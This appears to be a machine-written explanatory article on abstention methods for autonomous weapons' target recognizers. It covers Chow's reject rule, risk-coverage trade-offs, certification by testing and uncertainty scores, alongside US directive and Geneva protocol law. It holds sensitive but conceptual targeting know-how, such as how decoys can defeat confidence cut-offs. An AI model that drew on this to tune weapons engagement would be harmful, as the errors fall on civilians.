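# Selective prediction and learning to defer as a basis for weapons that abstain

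## What it means for a weapon to abstain

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition, but the proposed ones are similar. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the American definition with those of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the chair of a United Nations expert group. All three describe a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, and the chair's draft adds the verb "identify".

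Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once switched on, it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks for a kill, all without operator input. As Sari points out, navies and armies have so far used weapons of this kind mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now widening the range of both targets and places. Unlike a missile closing on a warship, which looks like very little else, a truck on a road looks like many other trucks.

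The target recognizer is the software that labels objects in sensor data and has to tell one truck from another. The military literature calls this automatic target recognition, or ATR. A modern recognizer is typically a neural network that engineers train on labelled images. For each new image, it produces a score for every type of object in its training data. An operator, not the recognizer, chooses what sort of thing to attack. On the usual assumption, which Sari sets out, the operator fixes a target profile in advance, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the weapon looks for things that match.

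Sometimes a weapon wrongly matches an object to a target, and the result may be a false engagement, meaning the use of force against an object that is not an intended and lawful target. A soldier who cannot make out what is moving behind a hedge can wait, look again, or call someone. Some machine learning methods give a model a similar option. Here, a system abstains when it gives no label or takes no action on a case because its uncertainty is too high.

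### An engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an operator sends a small armed drone to spend forty minutes looking for enemy tanks in a square of countryside ten kilometres on a side.

The drone first searches, flying a pattern while its camera sweeps the ground. It can stop during this search if the wind carries it out of the square or the forty minutes run out. Stopping for these reasons requires a clock and a position fix, but no target recognition.

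The next stage is detection, in which software picks out a patch of the image that stands out from the background, such as something warm and about the size of a vehicle. If fog or smoke has spoiled the picture, the software can discard the frame and wait for a better one. If the software fails to detect a tank, that is a miss, not an abstention, because the system registered nothing to be uncertain about.

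Then the recognizer classifies the patch. Suppose it gives 0.55 to "tank", 0.40 to "truck" and 0.05 to everything else. It can report the top label or none. In the military literature, refusing to choose between known classes is called non-declaration. An out-of-library object, one of a type absent from the training data, poses a different problem. If the training data had no pictures of combine harvesters, the recognizer has no correct label for one, but it may still give "tank" the highest score.

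The decision to act is separate from the label and comes after it. A score of 0.55 may be high enough to mark a possible target on a map but far too low to justify dropping a warhead. So a weapon can have a label and still abstain from acting on it. The decision rule can also consider facts that have little to do with the label, such as people standing close to the vehicle.

In the last stage, the drone dives. It can still abstain by pulling away until the warhead goes off, and it may have reason to, because its camera captures more detail at two hundred metres than at two thousand.

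When a weapon abstains, it does not act on its own label. The designer chooses separately what happens next. If a radio link is working, the weapon can send the image to an operator, who decides whether to engage. If no one decides to engage, the weapon holds fire. The weapon can therefore engage on its own label, hold fire, or refer the decision to an operator.

The weapon also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't answer, because operators are busy and enemies jam radios. If no answer counts as a refusal, the weapon holds fire. If it attacks after ten seconds unless the operator objects, it has only delayed acting on a doubtful label, which isn't really abstaining.

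When a recognizer gives "ambulance" a very high score and the drone flies on, the drone has not abstained either, because it has classified the object as a non-target. This looks the same as abstention from the outside, so counting the times a weapon did not fire reveals little about how it handles uncertainty. Holding fire is also not always harmless. A drone hunting tanks usually just misses an opportunity, but if a Phalanx holds fire against a real missile, the ship may be lost.

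### The methods in outline

Selective prediction pairs a model with a rule that determines, for each case, whether to use the model's answer. Statisticians also call it classification with a reject option. Two quantities describe its performance: the acceptance rate, which is the share of cases on which the system acts (called coverage in the selective-prediction literature), and the selective risk, which is the error rate on those cases.

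In a hypothetical example, a recognizer that must label all 1,000 vehicles it sees gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. If a rule withholds the 300 labels with the lowest scores, and 14 of the remaining 700 are wrong, the acceptance rate is 70% and the selective risk is 14/700, or 2%. The other 66 errors are among the 300 withheld labels, an error rate of 22%. Withholding 300 labels at random would have left the error rate at about 8%, or about 56 wrong labels among the remaining 700, so the rule lowers the error rate only because wrong labels tend to have low scores.

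Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. Engineers set the score threshold for including a label using calibration data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. For a clear image the set might contain only "tank", and for a murky one it might contain "tank" and "truck". A weapon could then engage only when every label in the set is a permitted target. The chosen probability is called the set coverage. It is different from the acceptance rate, which selective prediction also calls coverage. Because set coverage is an average over all cases, including murky ones, a figure of 95% does not guarantee that 95% of strikes would hit a permitted target.

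In learning to defer, engineers train the system to choose between its own answer and that of a human expert, in this case the operator, using data on how the expert performs. Under plain selective prediction, an operator might receive every case that is hard for the model. A system that has learned to defer also accounts for whether the operator would do any better, since some conditions, such as thick fog, may make a case hard for both.

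Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. In the mildest kind, covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. A tank covered in snow may look unfamiliar to the system, but it is still a tank. In worse kinds, the correct label changes too. The same model of pickup may belong to farmers in one district and to a militia in the next, so two nearly identical pictures need different labels. Every percentage in the last few paragraphs measures performance on test data, and applies to a battlefield only as far as the battlefield resembles that data.

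### What the rules already require

The nearest thing to an abstention rule in US policy is a clause in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the 2023 text, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

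Those two responses are the ones just described, holding fire and asking an operator. The clause applies when a weapon cannot stay within its limits, and the limits it specifies are time and place. The drone above could meet those with a clock and a position fix. Whether "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" includes an unclear image, or a score of 0.55, is open to interpretation. A commander who intends to strike tanks presumably does not intend to strike things that might be tanks, so the clause can be read to cover doubt, but the directive does not state this explicitly.

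The clause also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It still applies to systems that are exempt from the directive's special review by senior officials, such as operator-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against missiles. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber operations.

Other paragraphs deal with distribution shift without using the term. Senior officials must review a modified version of an approved weapon again if its algorithms, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside the original approval. The services must also monitor for changes in the environment that call for more testing. Both provisions rely on people noticing changed conditions and responding over weeks or months, so neither helps a drone that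 encounters an unfamiliar object, such as a combine harvester, during a mission.

International law approaches abstention from the perspective of the person attacked. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Under Article 50(1), where there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), where there is doubt whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

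Article 52(3) concerns how an object is being used, but a recognizer mostly identifies the object's type. It may give "school" a score of 0.99 and provide no information about whether a mortar crew is in the playground. A weapon that abstains only when the label is uncertain would not abstain in this case, even though the school's status is completely in doubt, unless its designers had kept schools off the list of permitted targets.

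Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Under 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that this duty is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the protocol. Under 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. "Becomes apparent" is a higher bar than "doubt", because the duty to cancel requires some positive sign that the target is wrong, while the presumptions apply as soon as the attacker cannot tell. A weapon that broke off its dive because its score had fallen would be stopping earlier than 57(2)(b) alone requires.

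Charles Trumbull, a lawyer who has written on autonomous weapons and existing law, takes the view that the law does not require certainty. The word "feasible" in Article 57 also suggests this, since a duty to do what is feasible is a duty of effort. If Trumbull is right, a selective risk above zero does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. Requiring certainty would rule out every recognizer and most human gunners. But an engineer would still not know whether a selective risk of 2%, or even 0.2%, is low enough.

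Sari and the ICRC also disagree about when the duty to verify must be met. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular bridge can check the bridge before launch, but one who sends it to find tanks in a ten-kilometre square has no particular tank to check. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must still meet the duty in full before launch. Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and picking out the individual target. He argues that because the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon will hit, it remains open until something has identified that person or object, and so can't be fully met at activation.

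This disagreement affects both the proportionality assessment and the purpose of abstention. An attacker cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage until there is a verified target, so if verification stays open after launch, the proportionality assessment does too. On the ICRC's reading, an operator may launch only when the checks made beforehand are enough, and abstention is an extra protection against a faulty recognizer. On Sari's reading, part of verification remains to be done after launch, when the drone may be out of contact. Of his four elements, a measure of doubt most resembles assessing reliability, so a weapon that cannot abstain would lack part of what the law expects after launch. That would not mean a machine can do all of the verification, and the ICRC holds that no one may ever delegate legal assessments to a machine.

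Sari's account of the duty seems more convincing for weapons that search for targets by category, because it is hard to see how anyone could verify an object that no one has found yet. The ICRC could reply that this is a reason not to launch such weapons where civilians may be present, and the timing argument does not rebut that.

None of these texts quantifies doubt. The protocol uses the words "doubt", "feasible" and "apparent", and the directive uses "sufficient confidence". The directive leaves the figures to be set later, making the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

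### A directive under revision and a treaty postponed

The American clause may change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

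A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the department would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. In late July, with the update still pending, Tan (2026) argued for a modest revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reasoning that people could not agree on what the term "autonomous weapons" covers.

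The direction of Pentagon policy gives Gallego's worry some basis. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The department then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is also building a command for such weapons. Hegseth proposed it, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

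As of early December, there is no public report of a new version of the directive, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one and, if so, whether it includes the clause on terminating an engagement or going back to the operator. The 2023 wording is the latest public version.

No treaty has filled the gap either. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The treaty's review conference took up the subject in Geneva in November.

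About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that there was no commitment to make the accord binding.

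Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the final night of the conference, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, while the conference's Swiss chair called the same result a significant achievement. Both accounts agree that the states will keep talking and have not decided the legal force of any eventual text. A new treaty is therefore unlikely to specify how much uncertainty is acceptable when a weapon fires for at least the next two years, and designers will have to rely on the 1977 protocol and the Pentagon's interpretation of its own directive.

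Existing rules therefore call for a weapon, or the people responsible for it, to stop in certain circumstances, and they describe those circumstances in legal terms that are open to argument and that software cannot execute. With machine learning, software can compute an uncertainty score from a camera image in a fraction of a second and compare it with a threshold. But that score measures how the image relates to earlier images, while the legal doubt is about whether a person or thing may be attacked. Can a weapon meet these rules by abstaining on the basis of such a score?

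## When to hold fire: the reject rule and its cost

A score affects what a weapon does only once someone picks the cut-off below which it holds fire. A weapon with a cut-off of 0.6 behaves very differently from one with the same recognizer and a cut-off of 0.999. The protocol and the directive give no number, so a designer has to find one elsewhere. The oldest method, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, derives the cut-off from the penalties assigned to being wrong and to not acting.

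### Chow's rule

The reject rule uses three costs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, write them as Cc for a correct answer, Ce for an error and Cr for a rejection, which here means an abstention. Cc is normally the smallest and Ce the largest.

Suppose the recognizer's top label has a probability p of being right, leaving aside for now where p comes from. If the system uses the label, it incurs Cc with probability p and Ce with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is

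p × Cc + (1 − p) × Ce.

If it abstains, the cost is Cr whatever the object was. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

Cr < p × Cc + (1 − p) × Ce.

Subtracting Cc from both sides gives Cr − Cc < (1 − p) × (Ce − Cc). Dividing by Ce − Cc then gives the rule: abstain when p is below 1 − t, where

t = (Cr − Cc) / (Ce − Cc).

The quantity t is the largest chance of error worth accepting. If a correct answer costs nothing, an abstention costs 1 and an error costs 100, then t is 0.01 and the system should act only when p is at least 99%. If an abstention costs 20 instead, the cut-off for p falls to 80%. Multiplying all three costs by ten does not change t, so when Cc is zero the designer only needs to decide how many abstentions are as bad as one error.

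A weapon needs a slightly different version of Chow's rule. Chow's p is the probability of the top label, but if a recognizer gives 0.5 to each of two kinds of enemy tank, its top label has a probability of only 0.5 even though the total probability of an enemy tank is 1. When the decision is whether to strike, p should be the probability that the object is a permitted target of any kind. Holding fire also carries no loss if the object is a bus, but may carry a considerable one if it is a tank. If a missed target carries a loss of M and a false engagement a loss of E, striking has the lower expected loss when p/(1 − p) is greater than E/M. With E at 100 and M at 1, the cut-off is 99.01% instead of 99%, so the simpler formula will do for the examples below.

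Chow proved the rule optimal on the assumption that the system has the true probabilities (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*). A real recognizer has only estimates of them. Fumera and colleagues later found that when the estimates are inaccurate, a single cut-off may no longer be the best choice, and a separate one for each class can do better (described in Turnbaugh, 2009, *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, an Air Force dissertation on target recognition).

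### Trading acceptance against error

Moving the cut-off changes both the acceptance rate and the selective risk. To write the two as formulas, let g(x) be 1 if the system acts on case x and 0 if it abstains, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With E[ ] for the average over all cases, the definitions that Ruggieri and Pugnana give are

acceptance rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(X)] / E[g(X)].

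To see the whole trade, an engineer sorts the test cases by score, accepts them one at a time from the top, and plots the selective risk against the acceptance rate. This is the risk-coverage curve, which Ruggieri and Pugnana trace to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work on selective classification. The hypothetical recognizer that mislabelled 80 of 1,000 vehicles might have a curve that runs through these points:

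| Cases accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Error rate in the batch just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 700 | 14 | 2% | 4% |
| 800 | 22 | 2.75% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 29% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Chow's t limits the chance of error in each case, whereas a cap on selective risk limits the average across the cases acted on. With a cap of 2%, this recognizer may act on 700 cases, including a batch of 300 in which 4% of the labels are wrong. With t at 2%, Chow's rule would exclude most of that batch. A weapon with a selective risk of 2% can therefore make single strikes that have more than a 2% chance of being wrong, though a commander told only the 2% figure could reasonably assume otherwise. The duties in Article 57 apply to each attack, which is a reason to prefer the limit on individual cases, provided the probabilities are accurate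 enough to apply it.

Raising the cut-off can lower accuracy, which is called a reversal. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proved that reversals never occur if, and only if, the predictions in any band of scores are on average no more accurate than those above the band. Accuracy above a low cut-off is a weighted average of the accuracy above a higher cut-off and the accuracy in the band between them, so removing the band helps only if the band was less accurate. Doku's tests used film recommendations, online shopping and hospital records. On film ratings that drifted over time, a confidence signal based on the number of past ratings produced as many reversals as abstaining at random did. A good decoy could also cause reversals in a target recognizer. If an inflatable tank scores higher than most real ones, raising the cut-off discards real tanks and keeps the decoy.

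### The school-bus weapon

A hypothetical weapon in Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) shows how severe Chow's rule can be. The weapon is a drone that loiters over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it. In testing, it recognizes 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles.

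How bad this is depends on the mix of vehicles the drones meet, which Trumbull does not specify. Suppose drones of this type meet 5 armoured vehicles and 95 school buses, where the buses stand for any civilian vehicles that the recognizer confuses at the same rate. If the drones strike everything they recognize as a target, they hit on average 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 armoured vehicles and 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 buses. Real targets then make up 4.95/14.45, or 34%, of the vehicles they strike.

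Redoing the calculation in odds shows what would have to change. Before the recognizer processes an image, the odds that the vehicle is armoured are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The label "armoured vehicle" multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an armoured vehicle gets that label divided by the probability that a bus does. Here the ratio is 0.99/0.10 = 9.9, so the odds become 9.9 to 19, which is again a probability of 34%.

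With Cc = 0, Ce = 100 and Cr = 1, the weapon may fire only when the probability of a real target is above 99%, or odds above 99 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, that takes a likelihood ratio above 99 × 19 = 1,881. The recognizer's output is only yes or no, and a yes has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, so under Chow's rule this weapon never fires. To fix that through the recognizer alone, engineers would have to cut the share of buses it mistakes for targets from one in ten to below one in 1,900. Changing the costs is no easier, since firing at a 34% probability makes sense only if holding fire is at least about two-thirds as bad as hitting a bus.

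The 99% figure is true but of little use to the person launching the drone. Turnbaugh distinguishes the engineer's measure, classification accuracy, from the warfighter's, label accuracy. Classification accuracy is the share of real objects of a type that get the right label, and label accuracy is the share of labels that are right. To address this problem, Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, built a spreadsheet for comparing recognizers. ROC curves, the standard plots of hits against false alarms, give the chance that the recognizer declares a target when one is present, but a user needs the chance that a target is present when the recognizer declares one.

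Trumbull's own remedies do not change the recognizer. The operator could send the drone at night, when buses are empty, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked. The exclusion zones change the odds of meeting a bus, and flying at night lowers the cost of an error. If the zones leave one bus for every five armoured vehicles, a declared target is real 98% of the time, still short of the 99% cut-off. If hitting an empty bus is a tenth as bad as hitting an occupied one, Ce is 10 and the cut-off falls to 90%, but in the original traffic a declared target is real only 34% of the time. With both measures in place, the weapon may fire. The calculation then depends on the operator's estimate of how many buses remain on the roads, which the recognizer cannot check.

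A rule that never lets a weapon fire may look like a broken rule, but a military analyst reached the same result in the 1990s. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, modelled an air-defence system with four imperfect sources of identification: a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, automatic recognition, visual observation and a shared data network. The performance figures were invented. Each combination of readings has a likelihood ratio, and the least-cost rule is to declare an aircraft hostile only if that ratio exceeds

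(friends / hostiles) × (added cost of declaring a friend hostile / added cost of not declaring a hostile one).

When 90% of aircraft are friendly, Ralston's penalties for errors put this threshold at 81. The system then declares 13% of hostile aircraft hostile, along with 0.06% of friendly ones. When 99% are friendly, which could happen several days into a successful air campaign, the threshold rises to 891, even though the sensors are the same. The strongest combination of readings has a ratio of only 270, so the policy with the lowest expected penalty is never to declare anything hostile, and Ralston accepts "never engage" as an appropriate rule of engagement for that case. In a third case, Ralston assumed equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft and the same penalty for mistaking either kind for the other. Many more combinations of readings then justified a hostile declaration.

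### Certifying a cut-off by testing

Chow's rule relies on the recognizer's probabilities. A designer who distrusts them can use the scores only to rank inputs and choose the cut-off from test results. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced an algorithm of this kind for neural networks in 2017, building on El-Yaniv and Wiener's analysis of what can be guaranteed from a finite sample. The designer sets the highest tolerable selective risk and looks for the cut-off that accepts the most inputs without exceeding it.

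To test a cut-off, the engineer discards the calibration cases that fall below it and counts the errors among the rest. The engineer then calculates the highest true selective risk at which a count this low would not be very unlikely. The cut-off passes if that upper limit is below the target.

The arithmetic is simplest when there are no errors. If a recognizer's true selective risk were 0.1%, the chance of it getting n independent accepted cases right in a row would be 0.999 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. So 2,995 accepted trials without an error support a selective risk under 0.1% at 95% confidence, meaning that a recognizer with a true risk of 0.1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. A limit of 1% takes only 299 error-free trials.

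These figures are minimums. One error among the accepted cases raises the number of trials needed to show an error rate below 0.1% from 2,995 to about 4,740. An engineer who tries ten cut-offs on the same data and keeps the best is more likely to find one that passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level among the ten, which raises the requirement to 5,296 error-free trials. Only accepted cases count as trials, so a weapon that acts on one case in ten needs about 30,000 cases to produce 2,995 trials, and a more cautious weapon needs even more.

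The trials also have to be independent. A thousand video frames from one pass over one tank are much closer to one trial than to a thousand, because whatever causes the recognizer to make an error in one frame is probably present in the next.

Even a flawless certificate applies only to the test conditions, including the mix of objects. If engineers tested Trumbull's recognizer on equal numbers of armoured vehicles and buses, 91% of the targets it declared would be armoured vehicles. With 5 armoured vehicles and 95 buses, the figure would be 34%, even if the recognizer and the image quality were the same.

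### Limits in place of prices

Unlike Chow's rule, certification doesn't require numbers for how bad each outcome is, which for weapons are the hardest part to settle. Nobody can defensibly show that hitting a school bus is 100 times as bad as sparing a tank, rather than 1,000 or 10,000 times. Laine and Bauer (2008) start from this problem in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*. They ask the decision maker to set limits instead, and a computer then searches for the cut-offs that perform best within those limits, taking into account the time the system needs. They tested this on radar data from ten kinds of ground target, comparing two ways of combining two radar channels.

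The approach comes from Laine's 2005 Air Force dissertation, *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, and Turnbaugh writes out a later version in full. Upper limits apply to critical errors, which confuse hostile objects with friendly or neutral ones, and to non-critical errors, which get the type wrong but the side right. Lower limits apply to the true positive rate and to the share of cases that receive a label. The system makes no declaration when a score falls inside a window, whose centre and half-width the search can adjust. With a centre of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.3, for instance, the system would declare an object hostile above 0.8 and friendly below 0.2.

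An officer who could not assign a numerical penalty to a false engagement can still set a limit, such as no more than one wrong target in every thousand declared, and testers can check whether a system complies. The search may also show that no cut-off satisfies all the limits. In heavy civilian traffic, Trumbull's recognizer can keep false targets to 1% only by never firing, and it is better to learn this before buying the weapon.

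But the limits have to be on the right quantities. Turnbaugh's critical-error rate combines two kinds of error: labelling a friendly or neutral vehicle hostile, and labelling a hostile vehicle friendly or neutral. In one experiment, where the system had to label every object, it made 332 critical errors in 3,600 cases (9.2%), 185 of the first kind and 147 of the second. The rate would be the same if all 332 had been friendly vehicles labelled hostile. A single limit on this rate therefore treats a missed enemy and a false engagement as equally bad, which is a cost judgement even though no cost appears in the formula.

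A limit on false alarms can mislead just as the 99% figure did. Ralston also considered capping the chance of declaring a friendly aircraft hostile at 1%. At roughly that error rate, the four-source system declares half of all hostile aircraft hostile. Among 10,000 aircraft, 99% of them friendly, it would declare 99 friendly aircraft and 50 hostile ones to be hostile, so two-thirds of its declared targets would be friendly. To limit the share of declared targets that are wrong, a designer needs an estimate of how common real targets are, as under Chow's rule. Laine's framework brings together the engineer's and the warfighter's measures, and Laine found that the results were sensitive to the assumed mix of targets, the permitted level of rejection and the acceptable error rates.

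The lower limit on labelled cases is especially questionable in a weapon. A minimum output keeps a system that sorts images for analysts useful, but the right number of engagements may be zero for a weapon that has met little except civilian traffic, and a required minimum lowers its cut-off. Ralston found that tight error caps with mediocre sensors left a large fraction of aircraft without any declaration. A buyer may see that as a defect, even though the caps require it.

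Even a well-chosen cap on the error rate implies a judgment about how many correct strikes to give up to avoid one false engagement. Suppose that every accepted case in the table above led to a strike. A 2% cap accepts only the first 700 cases. The next 100 would have brought 92 correct strikes and 8 false engagements, so whoever chose the cap has in effect judged that avoiding one false engagement is worth giving up at least 11.5 correct strikes. A 3% cap accepts those 100 cases and implies a lower ratio. Such a ratio is implied beyond this example too because, as Ruggieri and Pugnana report, the cost-based and limit-based versions of the problem have similar optimal strategies. The ratio also depends on the data. If a recognizer sees more easy cases, the same 2% cap admits doubtful cases that are much more likely to be wrong, because the easy cases lower the average error rate.

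Laine and Bauer's method is still the more practical way to set a cut-off, because officers can agree on a limit but could never agree on how to weigh one kind of error against another. Ralston's weights rest largely on what Ralston calls "subjective command judgments", but they are stated openly, so a commander or a lawyer can dispute them. A designer can get some of both advantages by setting the limit first and then calculating, from the test data, how many more targets the weapon misses for each false engagement it avoids. Whoever approves the weapon should see that number.

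## How a target recognizer measures doubt, and when the measure fails

How well a cut-off works depends on the score it applies to. Chow's rule requires true probabilities, and even a cut-off chosen by testing requires wrong labels to score lower than right ones. A neural network's scores may not meet either condition. Engineers can compute a score in several ways, and each responds to some causes of error and misses others.

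### Too many matches, or none

Turnbaugh tests separately for two problems. An object may resemble several known classes, as when a murky image fits a tank and a truck about equally well. The recognizer should then decline to name a class (a non-declaration). Or the object may be out-of-library, like a combine harvester, and resemble none of the known classes.

A closer image may show whether the vehicle is a tank or a truck, but it won't help with the harvester. Engineers can test how a score handles tanks and trucks by collecting more pictures of them. To test how it handles unknown objects such as the harvester, they have to choose which objects to include, and they can't include everything that might be in a field.

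### The top softmax probability

The most common score comes from a network's raw outputs, called logits, one for each class. For example, a simplified recognizer with three classes might give an image logits of 2.0 for "tank", 1.68 for "truck" and −0.4 for "bus". The softmax function raises e to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 5.37 and 0.67, and divides each result by their total, 13.43. The resulting probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the largest, 0.55, is the score.

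The three numbers always add up to 1 because of the division, whatever is in the picture. Suppose a picture of a combine harvester produces logits of −3, −8 and −9. All three are low, which might have served as a warning, but softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the probability of "tank" is 0.99.

Two variants use the whole list of probabilities or scores. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

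H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

One measure of doubt is the entropy of the recognizer's class scores. Scores of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.22 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three classes. In a 2007 dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Mark Friend withheld a label when the entropy exceeded a limit set from training data. Turnbaugh, at the same institute, divided the gap between the two highest scores by the range of all the scores. In one example, the two highest scores are 0.48 and 0.42 and the lowest is 0.01, so the gap is 0.06 and the range is 0.47. The gap is about 13% of the range, so the system gives a label if the required minimum is 10% but withholds it if the minimum is 20%.

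Entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities are both good at detecting a near tie. On the harvester they do no better than the top probability, because a top probability of 0.99 leaves almost no entropy and a very wide gap.

### Disagreement and distance

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, each from a different random start. Suppose five of them give "tank" probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.28 and 0.20, which average 0.65. The average would be the same if all five gave 0.65, but then the image would be ambiguous to every network, whereas the first five have learned rules that give conflicting results on this image. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.34 in the first and zero in the second.

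Disagreement can therefore reveal an unfamiliar object that a single network would label with a high score. But the networks usually share their training data. If every training picture of a tank shows it from the side, all five may agree on the same wrong label for a view from above. Five networks also need more computing power than one, which matters on a small drone. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) avoids training several networks by comparing versions of one network saved at different points in its training.

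A distance score asks how far an object lies from the training examples of a class. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

r² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of measurements taken from the object, μ is the class average and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how the measurements vary together. When they vary independently, the formula reduces to counting standard deviations, squaring them and adding up. If tanks in the training data average 7 metres long with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 60°C at their hottest point with a standard deviation of 10, then an object 7.6 metres long and 90°C at its hottest is two deviations out on one measurement and three on the other. Its r² is 4 + 9 = 13.

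Friend used this distance to reject unknown objects, usually setting the limit for each class at the largest distance among the training examples that the recognizer had labelled correctly. A single unusual example could therefore raise the limit a lot. A more serious weakness is that the distance depends on what the engineers chose to measure. If they chose length and temperature, a harvester similar to a tank in both would be close to the average tank and would not be rejected. Turnbaugh found this problem in real radar data, where the unknown vehicles occupied the same regions as the known ones. The recognizer may also reject a real tank, for example one covered in snow, because it is far from every tank in the training set.

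### A trained rejection output

Engineers can also train a network to reject inputs directly, through an extra output or a separate detector. This training requires examples of "none of these", which are hard to find. Turnbaugh built a detector for each of ten known vehicles and used the other nine as stand-ins for everything unknown.

The better of two detector designs was right in 81% of cases when tested on its own, but a detector that rejected every vehicle would have scored 83%, because the test had five unknown vehicles for every known one. Turnbaugh's counts show that the design rejected 95% of the unknown vehicles but also 91% of the known ones.

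Later researchers have had more success. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, compared two trained rejection outputs with OpenMax, an older method that uses distances from each class to estimate the probability of an unknown class. On satellite images of ships, the trained outputs identified unknown imagery better. A trained rejection output of any design learns to distinguish known objects from the examples its engineers supplied as substitutes for unknown ones. Nothing in the training ensures that a new object will resemble those substitutes more than it resembles a target.

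### What the military tests found

Friend and Turnbaugh both used radar data collected at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Their recognizers are now outdated, but few tests show as fully what happens to known and unknown vehicles together. The input was a range profile, a graph of how strongly a vehicle reflects radar at each point along its length. The library contained five hostile vehicle types, including the T-72 tank and the Scud missile launcher, and five friendly or neutral types, including the Humvee and some civilian trucks. The five types used as unknowns were all military vehicles, such as the BMP-1 and the BTR-70, so the tests provide little evidence of how the recognizers would handle buses or farm machinery.

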